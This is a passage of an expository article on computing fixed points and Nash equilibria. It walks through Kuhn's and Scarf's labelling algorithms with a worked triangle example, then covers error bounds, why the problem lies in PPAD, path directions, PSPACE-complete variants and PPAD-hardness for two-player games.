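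Outside doors can lie only on the side where the last coordinate is zero, because each of the other sides lacks one of the labels 1 to d. In the triangle, this side is a row of grid points that starts with label 1, ends with label 2 and has no other labels. The label therefore switches an odd number of times along the row, so the number of outside doors is odd. In higher dimensions, the outside doors are the fully labelled cells of that side, and Sperner's lemma for one dimension lower shows that their number is odd.

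Every walk that enters the building and leaves again uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, an odd number of walks from outside end in fully labelled rooms. Any other fully labelled rooms come in pairs, joined by walks that start in one and end in the other, so the total number of fully labelled rooms is odd.

### A walk through five triangles

For example, the function F(a, b, c) = (c, a, b) rotates the triangle by a third of a turn, so its only fixed point is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With N = 4 there are 15 grid points and 16 small triangles, and the centre is not a grid point. All coordinates below are in quarters.

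On the side where c = 0, the function decreases the first coordinate of every grid point except (0,4,0), whose first coordinate is already zero. The labels along this side are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and the only outside door lies between (1,3,0) and (0,4,0). The walk evaluates F at these points:

| Grid point | Image under F | Decreasing coordinates | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3,0) | (0,1,3) | first, second | 1 |
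| (0,4,0) | (0,0,4) | second | 2 |
| (0,3,1) | (1,0,3) | second | 2 |
| (1,2,1) | (1,1,2) | second | 2 |
| (2,2,0) | (0,2,2) | first | 1 |
| (2,1,1) | (1,2,1) | first | 1 |
| (1,1,2) | (2,1,1) | third | 3 |

The walk goes as follows:

1. The triangle behind the outside door has (0,3,1) as its third corner. This has label 2, like (0,4,0), so the walk drops (0,4,0) and leaves through the door between (1,3,0) and (0,3,1).
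2. The next triangle adds (1,2,1), which also has label 2. The walk drops (0,3,1).
3. The new corner is (2,2,0), with label 1. The walk drops (1,3,0), which has the same label.
4. The new corner is (2,1,1), again with label 1. The walk drops (2,2,0).
5. The new corner is (1,1,2), with label 3. The triangle with corners (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2) has all three labels, so the walk ends.

The fixed point lies exactly at the centre of this triangle. The walk passed through five of the 16 triangles and used seven of the 15 grid points. On a finer grid, it passes through a smaller share of the triangles. With N = 1,000, the walk for the same function passes through 1,333 of the million triangles, because it runs almost straight from one corner of the large triangle to its centre.

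### Finding the first door

In the example, the outside door was easy to find by looking along one side. In higher dimensions, finding it means finding a fully labelled cell of the side, which is the original problem with one fewer dimension. One of Kuhn's two algorithms does this by starting at a corner of the simplex and working up through the dimensions.

Kuhn's other algorithm creates an entrance by adding a layer of cells outside the side where the last coordinate is zero. It labels the new grid points so that the enlarged grid has exactly one outside door. These labels don't depend on F. Each new point gets the number of its largest coordinate, or the smaller number if there is a tie.

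In the example, the new row runs from (5,0,−1) to (0,5,−1), with labels 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The only outside door is now in the middle of the row, between (3,2,−1) and (2,3,−1). From there the walk passes through four triangles of the new layer and leaves through the door between (1,3,0) and (0,4,0). It then continues through the same five triangles as before.

Because there is only one outside door, the walk cannot leave the building and must end in a fully labelled cell. That cell cannot be in the added layer, because every grid point there has a last coordinate of zero or less, and none has the last label.

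### How little F moves the points of the final cell

Let y be any point of a fully labelled cell. Let δ be the largest difference in any coordinate between two points of the cell, and let ω be the largest such difference between the images of two points of the cell. In Kuhn's subdivision, δ is at most 1/N.

For each coordinate i, the cell has a corner v with label i, where F does not increase coordinate i. The change in coordinate i at y can be split into three parts:

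F(y)_i − y_i = (F(y)_i − F(v)_i) + (F(v)_i − v_i) + (v_i − y_i)

The first part is at most ω, because y and v are in the same cell. The second is at most zero because of the label, and the third is at most δ. So F increases no coordinate of y by more than ω + δ.

A limit on decreases follows, because the coordinates of y and F(y) have the same sum. If one coordinate goes down, the other d must together go up by the same amount, and each can go up by at most ω + δ. No coordinate therefore changes by more than

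d · (ω + δ)

This makes y a weak approximate fixed point for any tolerance above d · (ω + δ). Talman gives this bound, as do Etessami and Yannakakis. The bound holds for every point of the cell, so an algorithm can return whichever is most convenient, such as the centre.

If F never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then ω is at most L/N and the bound becomes d(L + 1)/N. For the rotation, d is 2 and L is 1, so the bound is 4/N. With N = 4 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the rotation moves no point in the simplex by more than 1. It moves points in the final triangle by at most 1/4. With N = 1,000 the bound is 0.004, while the largest movement in the final triangle is 0.001.

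Part of the slack comes from the labels, which record which coordinate goes down but not by how much. Later algorithms often use vector labels, which keep the whole difference between v and F(v). A cell then counts as fully labelled if some weighted average of these differences over its corners is zero. The algorithm returns y*, the average of the corners with the same weights. Since the differences cancel, y* is also the weighted average of the corners' images. Each of those images is within ω of F(y*), so F moves y* by at most ω. Talman notes that this is a much better guarantee than d · (ω + δ), especially when the dimension is high. For the rotation, it would give the exact fixed point, because a rotation maps weighted averages to weighted averages.

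### Scarf's primitive sets

Scarf's original version starts from any finite set of points that covers the simplex densely enough, instead of a subdivision. Suppose a copy of the simplex lies inside the large one, with its sides parallel to the large one's, a point of the set on each side, and none in its interior. The points on its sides form a primitive set. A side of the copy that lies on the matching side of the large simplex needs no point. The copy must be small because the points are dense and none are in its interior.

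At each step, the algorithm drops one point and moves the sides, keeping them parallel to the old ones, until it reaches another primitive set. There is exactly one way to do this, so the path cannot branch, and primitive sets therefore serve as the rooms.

Scarf's algorithm reverses Kuhn's labeling rule, so a point gets label i if F does not decrease its coordinate i. It does this because some sides of the small copy may have no point on them and hence no label. If such a side lies where coordinate i of the large simplex is zero, it can be treated as a point with label i, because F cannot decrease a coordinate that is already zero. At the end of the path, the small copy contains, for every coordinate, a point at which F does not decrease that coordinate. The earlier argument, with increases and decreases swapped, then shows that F moves every point of the copy only slightly.

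Ivanov (2022), in *Scarf's theorems, simplices, and oriented matroids*, relates this to Kuhn's version. If the points form a regular grid, with a suitable rule for breaking ties between equal coordinates, the primitive sets that have a point for every side are exactly the sets of corners of Kuhn's cells. For other sets of points, the simplices that the primitive sets span can overlap, as in an example Scarf found, so they do not always form a subdivision.

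Being able to use any set of points is mathematically attractive, but it makes the replacement step harder because the algorithm has to work out which point comes next. On the regular grid, a subtraction is enough. According to Talman, Terje Hansen devised an efficient replacement rule in 1968, and Kuhn recognised it as a step between neighbouring cells of Freudenthal's subdivision. Almost all later algorithms use subdivisions, but *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets* keeps the original approach.

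### The final cell can be far from every fixed point

In one dimension, a fully labelled cell always contains a fixed point. F decreases the first coordinate at one end of the cell and increases it at the other, so by continuity F leaves that coordinate unchanged somewhere in between. Etessami and Yannakakis warn that in two or more dimensions, a fully labelled cell may not contain a fixed point.

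The rotation example can be changed to show this. Suppose the triangle is a rubber sheet, pinned at the 15 grid points and stretched between them so that its centre moves very close to the corner (1, 0, 0). Let G be the function that undoes the stretching, rotates the triangle as F does, and then stretches it again. The rotation takes grid points to grid points, and the stretching leaves them in place, so G and F agree at every grid point. The algorithm therefore takes the same walk for G as for F and ends in the same small triangle, where the first coordinate is at most 1/2. But the only fixed point of G is the centre's new position, where the first coordinate is almost 1.

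G varies sharply between the grid points, so ω is large and the error bound is weak. A finer grid would show the difference. But the same construction works on any finer grid that omits the centre, so no fixed N is fine enough for all continuous functions.

As N grows without limit for a single function F, the final cells shrink and F moves their points less and less. Because the simplex is compact, some subsequence of these points converges, and its limit is a fixed point. This completes the proof of Brouwer's theorem, but Scarf remarked that this last step is not constructive in general. We know from compactness that a convergent subsequence exists, but not which points belong to it or how large N must be before a point is within a given distance of the limit.

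Etessami and Yannakakis cite a proof that, for an algorithm that can only evaluate the function, no finite number of evaluations is always enough to find a strong approximate fixed point, even if the algorithm is given a limit on how much the function stretches distances. *A Hybrid Algorithm for the Computation of Fixed Points* combines Scarf's approach with a later one to produce an infinite sequence that converges to a fixed point, but such an algorithm cannot always determine when it is close enough to stop.

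### How long can the walk be?

Kuhn's subdivision has N^d cells. N must be about d(L + 1)/epsilon for the bound d(L + 1)/N to guarantee a tolerance of epsilon. Each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles N and so multiplies the number of cells by 2^d.

For Nash's function in the matching game, L is 37, and keeping gains to at most 0.1 requires a tolerance of about 0.00008. If the cube of profiles were a simplex, the bound would require an N of about 1.5 million, and therefore more than 10^18 cells. Enclosing the cube in a simplex makes the constants somewhat worse.

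The walk may visit only a tiny fraction of these cells, as it did for the rotation. Scarf conjectured that the running time would typically be polynomial in the number of variables. But Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989) proved in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* that, in the worst case, every algorithm based on function evaluations needs a number of steps exponential in both the digits of accuracy and the number of variables. The bound covers every general-purpose fixed-point algorithm, whether or not it uses cells and labels. It also applies to weak approximation, for which Scarf's method guarantees an answer after finitely many evaluations.

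The worst-case lower bound applies to algorithms that can only evaluate the function one point at a time, so it does not settle how hard it is to find an epsilon-equilibrium. For a game, the algorithm also has the payoff table and the formula for Nash's function, and it might be able to use them to find a shortcut.

### Restarting and refining

Kuhn's algorithms start at or outside the boundary and keep the same grid throughout, so a rough answer from a coarse grid doesn't help search a finer one. Talman surveys ways to reuse that answer, which several researchers found in the 1970s. Orin Merrill's 1971 method can start anywhere. It adds a dimension and places two copies of the domain on opposite sides of a thin slab. One copy has artificial labels that single out a cell at the chosen starting point, and the other has the true labels. The walk leads from the first copy to the second. The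 user then restarts from the answer with a smaller grid spacing.

B. Curtis Eaves, partly with Romesh Saigal, developed a homotopy method in 1972 that does not need to restart. It also adds a dimension, but fills it with layers of increasingly fine grids, so a single walk can continue from coarse to fine. At first, the grid spacing could shrink by a factor of at most two from one layer to the next. Gerard van der Laan and Talman later removed this limit. They also designed a restart method without the extra dimension. It starts at a single grid point and moves through cells of varying dimension, usually adding a dimension when it meets a new label.

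Talman adapted this last method to products of simplices and applied it to games with any number of players. The mixed profiles of a game already form a product of simplices, so they do not need to be enclosed in a larger simplex. If the function is smooth, occasional steps of Newton's method can speed up convergence considerably. These improvements save much work in practice, but they all still rely on evaluating the function, so the exponential lower bound applies to them too.

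## Why does Scarf's algorithm place the problem in PPAD?

Nobody has proved that an algorithm with access to the payoff table must take exponential time to find an epsilon-equilibrium, so complexity theorists compare the problem with others. The right comparison is with finding an end of a path in a huge graph, and Scarf's algorithm supplies the path.

### Problems that always have a solution

In an NP search problem, a solution is short and easy to check, and the task is to find one or report that none exists. The standard example is satisfiability, where the input is a logical formula and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

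A reduction from a search problem A to a search problem B consists of two polynomial-time algorithms, f and g. The algorithm f turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and g turns any solution of that instance into an answer to the original. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every NP search problem reduces to it. Satisfiability is one example.

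Every game has an epsilon-equilibrium, and a proposed one is easy to check from the payoff table. Search problems that always have a solution, such as this one and factoring a whole number into primes, are called total.

Nimrod Megiddo found a short argument that such problems are very unlikely to be NP-hard, which both Daskalakis and colleagues and Goldberg's survey retell. Suppose satisfiability did reduce to finding an epsilon-equilibrium, and take an unsatisfiable formula, one that no setting of the variables makes true. The reduction's first algorithm, f, turns the formula into a game. The game has an epsilon-equilibrium, which the second algorithm, g, turns into the answer "none exists". Anyone given the epsilon-equilibrium could check it and run g to confirm that answer, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal co-NP, which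 theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The argument relies on solutions being easy to check as well as guaranteed to exist. A shortest tour through a set of cities always exists, but finding it is NP-hard, and nobody knows a quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest. If we ask for an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff, existence is no longer guaranteed, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

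In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou proposed sorting total problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. Daskalakis and colleagues list four such arguments, each with its own class:

- A graph with a node of odd degree has another such node (PPA).
- A directed graph with an unbalanced node, whose incoming and outgoing edges differ in number, has another such node (PPAD).
- A directed graph without cycles has a node with no outgoing edge (PLS).
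- A function from n elements to n − 1 elements sends two of them to the same place (PPP).

### A graph with one known end

PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". Its reference problem is END OF THE LINE, which uses a graph whose nodes are all the n-bit strings. Two Boolean circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, each map an n-bit string to another. There is an edge from u to v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each node therefore has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The string of all zeros has an edge out and none in, and the task is to find any other end of a path.

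With three bits, for example, the edges might form two paths, 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 001, and one cycle, 010 → 111 → 010, with 100 isolated. Following the path from 000 leads to 011, but 110 and 001 are equally valid answers.

Finding the end of the path is trivial with eight nodes. With n = 100 there are more than 10^30 nodes, though the circuits may still be small. Checking a proposed end takes only a few runs of S and P, but following the path from the start may take exponentially many steps.

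PPAD is the class of all search problems that reduce to END OF THE LINE in polynomial time. Etessami and Yannakakis use an equivalent definition that is closer to how Scarf's algorithm works. Each instance has a set of candidate solutions with short names, and one candidate is the start. Polynomial-time algorithms must recognise a candidate, compute its successor and predecessor if it has them, and find the start. The solutions are the ends, other than the start, of the paths formed by linking each candidate to its successor.

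### Cells as nodes

Etessami and Yannakakis turn Kuhn's version of the walk into such a graph to place a fixed-point problem in PPAD. The nodes are the cells whose corners carry all the labels from 1 to d, whether or not they also carry the last label, d + 1. Two nodes are neighbours if their cells share a door.

A program must be able to reconstruct each cell from a short name. A cycle of d + 1 moves visits the cell's d + 1 corners, and each move takes 1/N from one coordinate and adds it to the next. We number each move by the coordinate that gains, so move 1 takes 1/N from the last coordinate and adds it to the first. The cell's name consists of the corner that move 1 reaches and the order of the other d moves.

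In the five-triangle example, with coordinates in quarters, the corner (1,3,0) and the order 2, 3 give (1,3,0), (0,4,0) and (0,3,1), the first triangle of the walk. The same corner with the order 3, 2 gives (1,3,0), (1,2,1) and (0,3,1), the second triangle. Given a cell's name, which consists of a starting corner and an order, a program can tell whether the cell is a node by computing all its corners, checking that they lie in the grid, evaluating the function at each and reading off the labels.

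The starting cell is behind the only outside door of Kuhn's added layer. To make this cell easy to write down, Etessami and Yannakakis choose N to be a multiple of d, N = md. On the outer side of the layer, the last coordinate is −1/N, so the other d coordinates sum to (md + 1)/N. Each corner there is labelled with the number of its largest coordinate, and every label from 1 to d must appear at some corner of the door. Each of the first d coordinates is therefore at least (m + 1)/N at the corner with its label and at least m/N at the door's other corners. Given their sum, exactly one of these coordinates must be (m + 1)/N at each corner, and the others must be m/N. Only one door satisfies this. With N = 4 and d = 2, its corners are (3,2,−1)/4 and (2,3,−1)/4.

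A program finds the neighbour across a door by replacing the corner opposite the door, using the addition and subtraction described earlier. Swapping the moves just before and just after that corner gives the neighbour's name.

As before, a fully labelled cell has one door and every other node has two. Both doors lead to other nodes, except at the start, where one leads outside. The ends of the paths are therefore the start and the fully labelled cells. In the example, the graph is a single path of nine nodes, with four triangles in the added layer followed by the five that the walk visits inside.

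### Giving the path a direction

So far the edges have no direction, which would place the problem only in the larger class PPA. Scarf's and Kuhn's algorithms don't need directions fixed in advance, because they record the door through which they entered a cell and leave by the other one. In PPAD, however, the successor must be computable from the node alone.

Adding a bit to each cell's name to record the entrance does not solve the problem, as Etessami and Yannakakis explain. A cell with two doors would become two nodes, one for each way of passing through it, so the graph would contain every path twice, once in each direction. The nine-node path of the example would become two nine-node paths, one from the start to the fully labelled triangle and one back. The second path would end at a copy of the starting cell, which would count as a correct answer to END OF THE LINE even though it is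 easy to compute and gives no information about fixed points.

Their solution is to derive the direction from the cell's labels and moves. Call an ordering of a list even if an even number of swaps restores the natural order, and odd otherwise. For a cell and one of its doors:

1. Start at the corner opposite the door and go once round the trip.
2. Write down the labels of the d corners of the door in the order in which they come up.
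3. Write down the numbers of the d + 1 moves in the order in which they come up.
4. If one ordering is even and the other odd, the edge leads out of the cell through this door. If both are even or both are odd, it leads in.

Here is the result for the five triangles. Each entry gives the ordering of the labels first and that of the moves second.

| Triangle | Name | Door where the walk enters | Door where it leaves |
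|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3,0); 2, 3 | even, even | odd, even |
| 2 | (1,3,0); 3, 2 | odd, odd | even, odd |
| 3 | (2,2,0); 2, 3 | even, even | odd, even |
| 4 | (2,2,0); 3, 2 | odd, odd | even, odd |
| 5 | (2,1,1); 2, 3 | even, even | none |

In two dimensions, the rule is easy to picture if the large triangle is drawn with (4,0,0) at the bottom left, (0,4,0) at the bottom right and (0,0,4) at the top. Someone following the path then goes through every door with the corner labelled 1 on their left and the corner labelled 2 on their right. Walking the path backwards would put label 1 on their right at every door. So someone in any triangle on the path can find the way forward without remembering how they got there, by leaving through the door that has label 1 on the left. Goldberg's survey gives the two-dimensional rule in this form, with labels 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2.

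The rule includes the moves because the round trip goes anticlockwise in upright triangles, where the ordering of the moves is even, and clockwise in inverted ones, where it is odd. Comparing the two orderings corrects for this reversal. In three dimensions, a door is a triangle with labels 1, 2 and 3, and the direction depends on whether someone about to walk through sees these labels in clockwise or anticlockwise order.

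Two things remain to be proved in general. The first is that the cells on either side of a door give it the same direction. The corners of the door come in the same order in both cells, so the ordering of the labels is the same. The orderings of the moves differ only by a swap of the first and last moves, so one is even and the other is odd, and the edge therefore leads out of one cell and into the other.

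The second is that a cell with two doors has one incoming edge and one outgoing edge. Let w be the corner opposite one door, and suppose that w has the same label as the k-th corner after it. Then this k-th corner is opposite the other door.

- Starting the trip there shifts the list of d + 1 moves by k places. A shift by one place takes d swaps, so this takes kd.
- For the labels, first bring the k-th label to the front, which takes k − 1 swaps. Then shift the list of d labels by k places, which takes k(d − 1).

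The total is kd + (k − 1) + k(d − 1) = 2kd − 1, which is always odd, so exactly one of the two orderings changes between even and odd. The two doors therefore get opposite directions. At the start, both lists for the outside door are in natural order, so that door leads in and the other leads out, as the definition of PPAD requires.

### Long paths, short names

A reduction must run in polynomial time, so the names of the cells must have polynomially many bits. Suppose the grid search has to reach a tolerance of t, meaning that the function moves the final point by less than t. Etessami and Yannakakis require both the grid spacing and the difference between the images of neighbouring points to be at most t/(2(d + 1)). If the function stretches distances by a factor of at most L, where L is at least 1, it is enough to take N = 2(d + 1)L/t, rounded up to a multiple of d. The number of bits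 in N is then roughly

log(2(d + 1)) + log L + log(1/t)

For Nash's function, L has polynomially many digits, even if the payoffs are huge. The tolerance t is epsilon² divided by a number with polynomially many digits, so log(1/t) is about 2 log(1/epsilon) plus a polynomial term. A name consists of d + 1 coordinates of about log N bits each and an ordering of d moves, so its length is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of bits in epsilon.

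For the matching game with epsilon = 0.1, N was about 1.5 million, if we again treat the cube of profiles as a simplex. Three coordinates determine the fourth, so a cell's name needs only three coordinates of 21 bits each and three bits for the order of the moves. These 66 bits distinguish more than 10^18 cells. With epsilon = 10^-6, N grows to about 1.5 · 10^16 and the number of cells to more than 10^48, but a name takes only 165 bits.

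This is why epsilon can be given in binary. An epsilon of 2^-n adds about 2n bits to N. But the bound depends on the number of bits in epsilon as well as in the game, so when epsilon is doubly exponentially small, the reduction is not polynomial in the size of the game alone.

### From the game to the path and back

The full reduction starts with a payoff table and a value of epsilon.

1. Compute how little Nash's function must move a profile to guarantee that it is an epsilon-equilibrium.
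2. Enclose the set of profiles in a simplex and extend the function to it. Moving each outside point to the nearest profile would mean solving an optimisation problem for every point. Etessami and Yannakakis instead project it onto the flat space that contains the profiles and then pull it towards a central profile until no probability is negative. This takes only rational arithmetic.
3. Choose N.
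4. Write down the circuits S and P. Each takes the name of a cell, computes the corners and their labels, finds the doors and their directions, and outputs the name of the next or the previous cell. Any polynomial-time algorithm for inputs of a fixed length can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size. Strings that do not name a node become isolated nodes.
5. Any solution of END OF THE LINE now names a fully labelled cell. Take a point y in it. This point may lie outside the set of profiles, so apply the extended function once more. The result is always a profile, and by continuity the function barely moves it either, provided that the tolerance in step 3 was slightly stricter than step 1 requires.

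The resulting profile has rational probabilities and is an epsilon-equilibrium. Steps 1 to 4 make up the algorithm f of the reduction, and step 5 is g. Finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a normal-form game is therefore in PPAD, for any number of players and with epsilon given in binary.

The solver of END OF THE LINE can return any end, because every fully labelled cell works equally well, even one on a path that Scarf's algorithm would never enter.

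### Games without a payoff table

The reduction uses the payoff table to evaluate Nash's function, which takes time proportional to the table's length. When there are many players, this table can be far longer than another description of the same game. In a polymatrix game, for example, every pair of players plays a small two-player game, and each player adds up their payoffs. With thirty players and two strategies each, the game can be described by 435 small tables containing 3,480 payoffs in total, whereas the full payoff table would have more than 32 billion entries. A reduction that takes polynomial time in the length of the full table could therefore take exponential time in the length of the short description.

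It then matters whether expected payoffs can be computed without the table. With n players and m strategies each, the naive sum has about m^n terms, but *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) points out that many well-known classes of games have a shortcut. In the polymatrix example, a player's expected payoff is the sum of 29 expected payoffs from two-player games. For anonymous games, a program can add the players one at a time and track only the probability of each possible count of choices. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) notes that, with a fixed number of strategies, this gives expected-payoff circuits of polynomial size and keeps high-precision approximation in PPAD.

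*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) reports a general result from 2006 that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD whenever a short sequence of arithmetic steps, with no division and only bounded values, computes the expected payoffs.

If an arbitrary circuit computes the payoffs, there may be no efficient way to calculate a player's expected payoff exactly. When everyone else tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is an average over exponentially many outputs of the circuit, and computing it can amount to counting the inputs for which the circuit outputs 1. According to *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014), Grant Schoenebeck and Salil Vadhan proved that, in such games with two strategies per player and a constant epsilon, finding an epsilon-equilibrium is at least as hard as a version of BPP, the class of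 problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve. Their upper bound is P^MA, in which a polynomial-time algorithm may call on a verifier that checks proofs using random bits. This is a much looser classification than membership in PPAD.

Game trees are another compact way to describe games, and for them membership in PPAD has recently proved useful in studying a different kind of equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their own part. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. For a game given by its payoff table, linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In a game tree, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might face, so there can be exponentially many strategies. How hard it is to find a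 correlated equilibrium over such plans was a well-known open problem.

In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, placed it in PPAD for games in which players never forget what they knew or did. Their proof starts from an epsilon-equilibrium, which a 2021 result by Etessami places in PPAD for such trees, again with epsilon in binary:

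1. If the players randomise independently according to an epsilon-equilibrium, the result is almost a correlated equilibrium, with gains of at most epsilon.
2. A polynomial-time procedure reduces it to a distribution over few combinations of plans without changing any deviation gain. A tree with ten possible endings needs at most 91 combinations.
3. For a fixed set of combinations, the best probabilities solve a linear program with rational coefficients. The smallest achievable maximum gain is therefore either exactly zero or above a threshold that can be computed in advance.
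4. If epsilon is below the threshold, the smallest achievable gain must be zero, and solving the linear program gives an exact correlated equilibrium.

The threshold is exponentially small but can be written with only polynomially many digits. If epsilon had to be a constant or 1/n, the last step would fail. Cheval and colleagues can go from an approximate to an exact solution because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, unlike those for a Nash equilibrium with three or more players.

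### An upper bound without a fast algorithm

Membership in PPAD means that finding an epsilon-equilibrium is no harder than END OF THE LINE. It doesn't provide a fast algorithm, because nobody knows one for END OF THE LINE. Following the path and checking every string in turn both take exponential time in the worst case. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* assumes that no algorithm does much better, so the running time must be nearly exponential in the length M of the description. This assumption is unproved. Proving it would be a major breakthrough because it would imply that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make every problem in PPAD easy. PPAD-hardness is the separate question of whether finding an epsilon-equilibrium is as hard as END OF THE LINE.

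### Any end, or the end of this path

Scarf's algorithm follows a path from its starting point to the fully labelled cell at the other end. The reduction to END OF THE LINE does not give a way to find that particular cell, because an algorithm for END OF THE LINE may return an end of a different path.

The problem becomes much harder if we ask for the end of the particular path that begins at the given starting node. A program can verify that a string is the end of some path, but there is no known short proof that it is the end of this one. Papadimitriou proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, and *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) builds on that theorem. PSPACE contains all problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Following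 the path is such an algorithm, since it needs to store only the current node. Completeness means that every problem in PSPACE reduces to this one, so a fast general method for finding the end of the path would give a fast method for all of them.

Goldberg and colleagues extend the result to methods that people use. Homotopy methods start from an easy function or game, gradually change it into the given one, and follow a fixed point or equilibrium as it changes. Finding the solution they would reach is PSPACE-complete. So is finding any solution that the Lemke-Howson algorithm could return in a two-player game, even though that algorithm is usually fast in practice. The algorithm can start with any pure strategy, so the proof must cover every choice. The proof uses two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, and whichever strategy the algorithm starts with, at least one copy does not contain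 it.

The result closest to Scarf's own walk is in Goldberg (2015), *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions*, which studies the walk through a triangle in which a circuit assigns the labels. An earlier proof had shown that finding any fully labelled triangle is PPAD-complete, by drawing the paths of a graph in the plane. Such paths have to cross, and the proof reconnected them at each crossing. This preserves the number of ends but can change which ends are connected, so the proof does not show how hard it is to find the end of a particular path. Goldberg instead drew paths that represent a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists", so that the walk from the start ends in one place if the formula is true and in another if it is false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so predicting where the walk ends is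 too. The theorem allows any circuit to assign the labels, so it does not show that the walk is equally hard to predict when the labels come from Nash's function.

Some rules for selecting one solution don't have this effect. If the rule selects the first solution in alphabetical order, anyone can refute a wrong claim that a solution is first by showing an earlier one. Goldberg notes that this puts the problem of finding the first solution in a lower class.

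A third task is to find an end where some path arrives, which is more restrictive than finding any end but less restrictive than finding the end of this path. In the plane, the labels 1, 2 and 3 run anticlockwise around a fully labelled triangle where a path arrives and clockwise around one where a path begins. Each path has one beginning and one arrival, and the given start accounts for one of the beginnings, so there is one more anticlockwise triangle than clockwise ones. Accepting only arrivals as solutions gives the class PPADS. This class contains PPAD, because any arrival also solves the problem of finding any end, but nobody has shown that the two classes are equal.

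*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this distinction also arises in games. In a two-player game without certain ties between best responses, every exact equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the graph of the Lemke-Howson algorithm, paths end at the equilibria with index +1 and begin at those with index −1. Finding an equilibrium of such a game, whatever its index, is in PPAD, while finding one with index +1 is PPADS-complete.

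The stag hunt's two pure equilibria have index +1, as all pure equilibria do, so its mixed equilibrium must have index −1. A solver that has to return an equilibrium with a positive index may therefore answer "both hunt the stag" or "both hunt a hare", but not the mixed equilibrium. Kontogiannis and colleagues connect the sign of the index to stability. Under a broad family of adjustment processes, an isolated equilibrium that attracts nearby play must have index +1, although having index +1 does not guarantee that an equilibrium attracts nearby play.

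## How hard is it to find an epsilon-equilibrium?

The difficulty depends on how fast epsilon shrinks as the game grows. If epsilon is one over a polynomial in the number of strategies, or smaller, then finding an epsilon-equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. For a fixed epsilon such as 0.01, there is an algorithm that is much faster than exponential, but probably no polynomial-time one. Polynomial-time algorithms do exist when the fixed epsilon is large enough, which for two players currently means about 0.31. Below, n is each player's number of pure strategies, and the number of players is fixed unless stated otherwise.

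### PPAD-completeness, down to two players

A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if END OF THE LINE reduces to it. Daskalakis and colleagues first proved that finding an epsilon-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, with epsilon written in binary so that it can be exponentially small. Two independent proofs then extended the result to three players. Daskalakis and colleagues had conjectured that two-player games were easier, since these always have rational equilibria. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too.

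Chen and colleagues then showed that the problem remains hard for a much larger epsilon. For any constant c > 0, finding an n^-c-equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. The result holds even for small c because one can pad a game with useless strategies. If the problem is hard for n strategies and epsilon = n^-6, adding useless strategies until there are N = n^60 leaves epsilon unchanged, but it now equals N^-0.1. The problem is no easier with more players, since one can always add a player whose choices affect nobody.

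So no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both n and 1/epsilon unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Adding a little random noise to the payoffs, to try to avoid specially constructed games, does not remove this difficulty. If the noise changes each payoff by at most σ, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-equilibrium of the original. An algorithm that was fast on average for noisy games would therefore find n^-c-equilibria quickly. Chen and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

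### Building a game from a path

To prove hardness, one has to turn any instance of END OF THE LINE into a game whose epsilon-equilibria reveal an end of a path. Daskalakis and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. They draw the graph inside a cube divided into tiny cubes of side 2^-m, where m is the number of bits in a node's name plus four. Each path of the graph becomes a line with right-angled bends. In three dimensions, the lines can pass each other without coming close, which is impossible in the plane.
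2. They define a function that moves the centre of each tiny cube by one of four small displacements. Three of these increase a single coordinate by α, and the fourth decreases all three coordinates by α. The fourth applies almost everywhere. The other three surround each line like insulation around a wire, so all four meet only where a line ends, other than at the known start. An average of the displacements can be zero only if all four contribute, so the function has fixed points only near those ends.
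3. They build a game in which three players with two strategies each represent a point in the cube, their probabilities of playing 1 being its coordinates. Many more players act as gates. Their payoffs force one player's equilibrium probability to be, for example, the sum or product of two others'. These gates read off the binary digits of the coordinates, work out the displacement, add it and feed the result back to the first three players. At equilibrium the point must equal itself plus the displacement, so it lies near the end of a path.
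4. They compress this game into one with three players. Each gate player interacts with only a few others, so three big players can share them out and act on their behalf. A big player's pure strategy names one small player and a move for it. A side game with high stakes makes the big players spread their probability almost evenly over the small players they represent.

Two big players are enough if the small players fall into two groups, each small player interacts only with players in the other group, and each payoff is a sum over these pairwise interactions.

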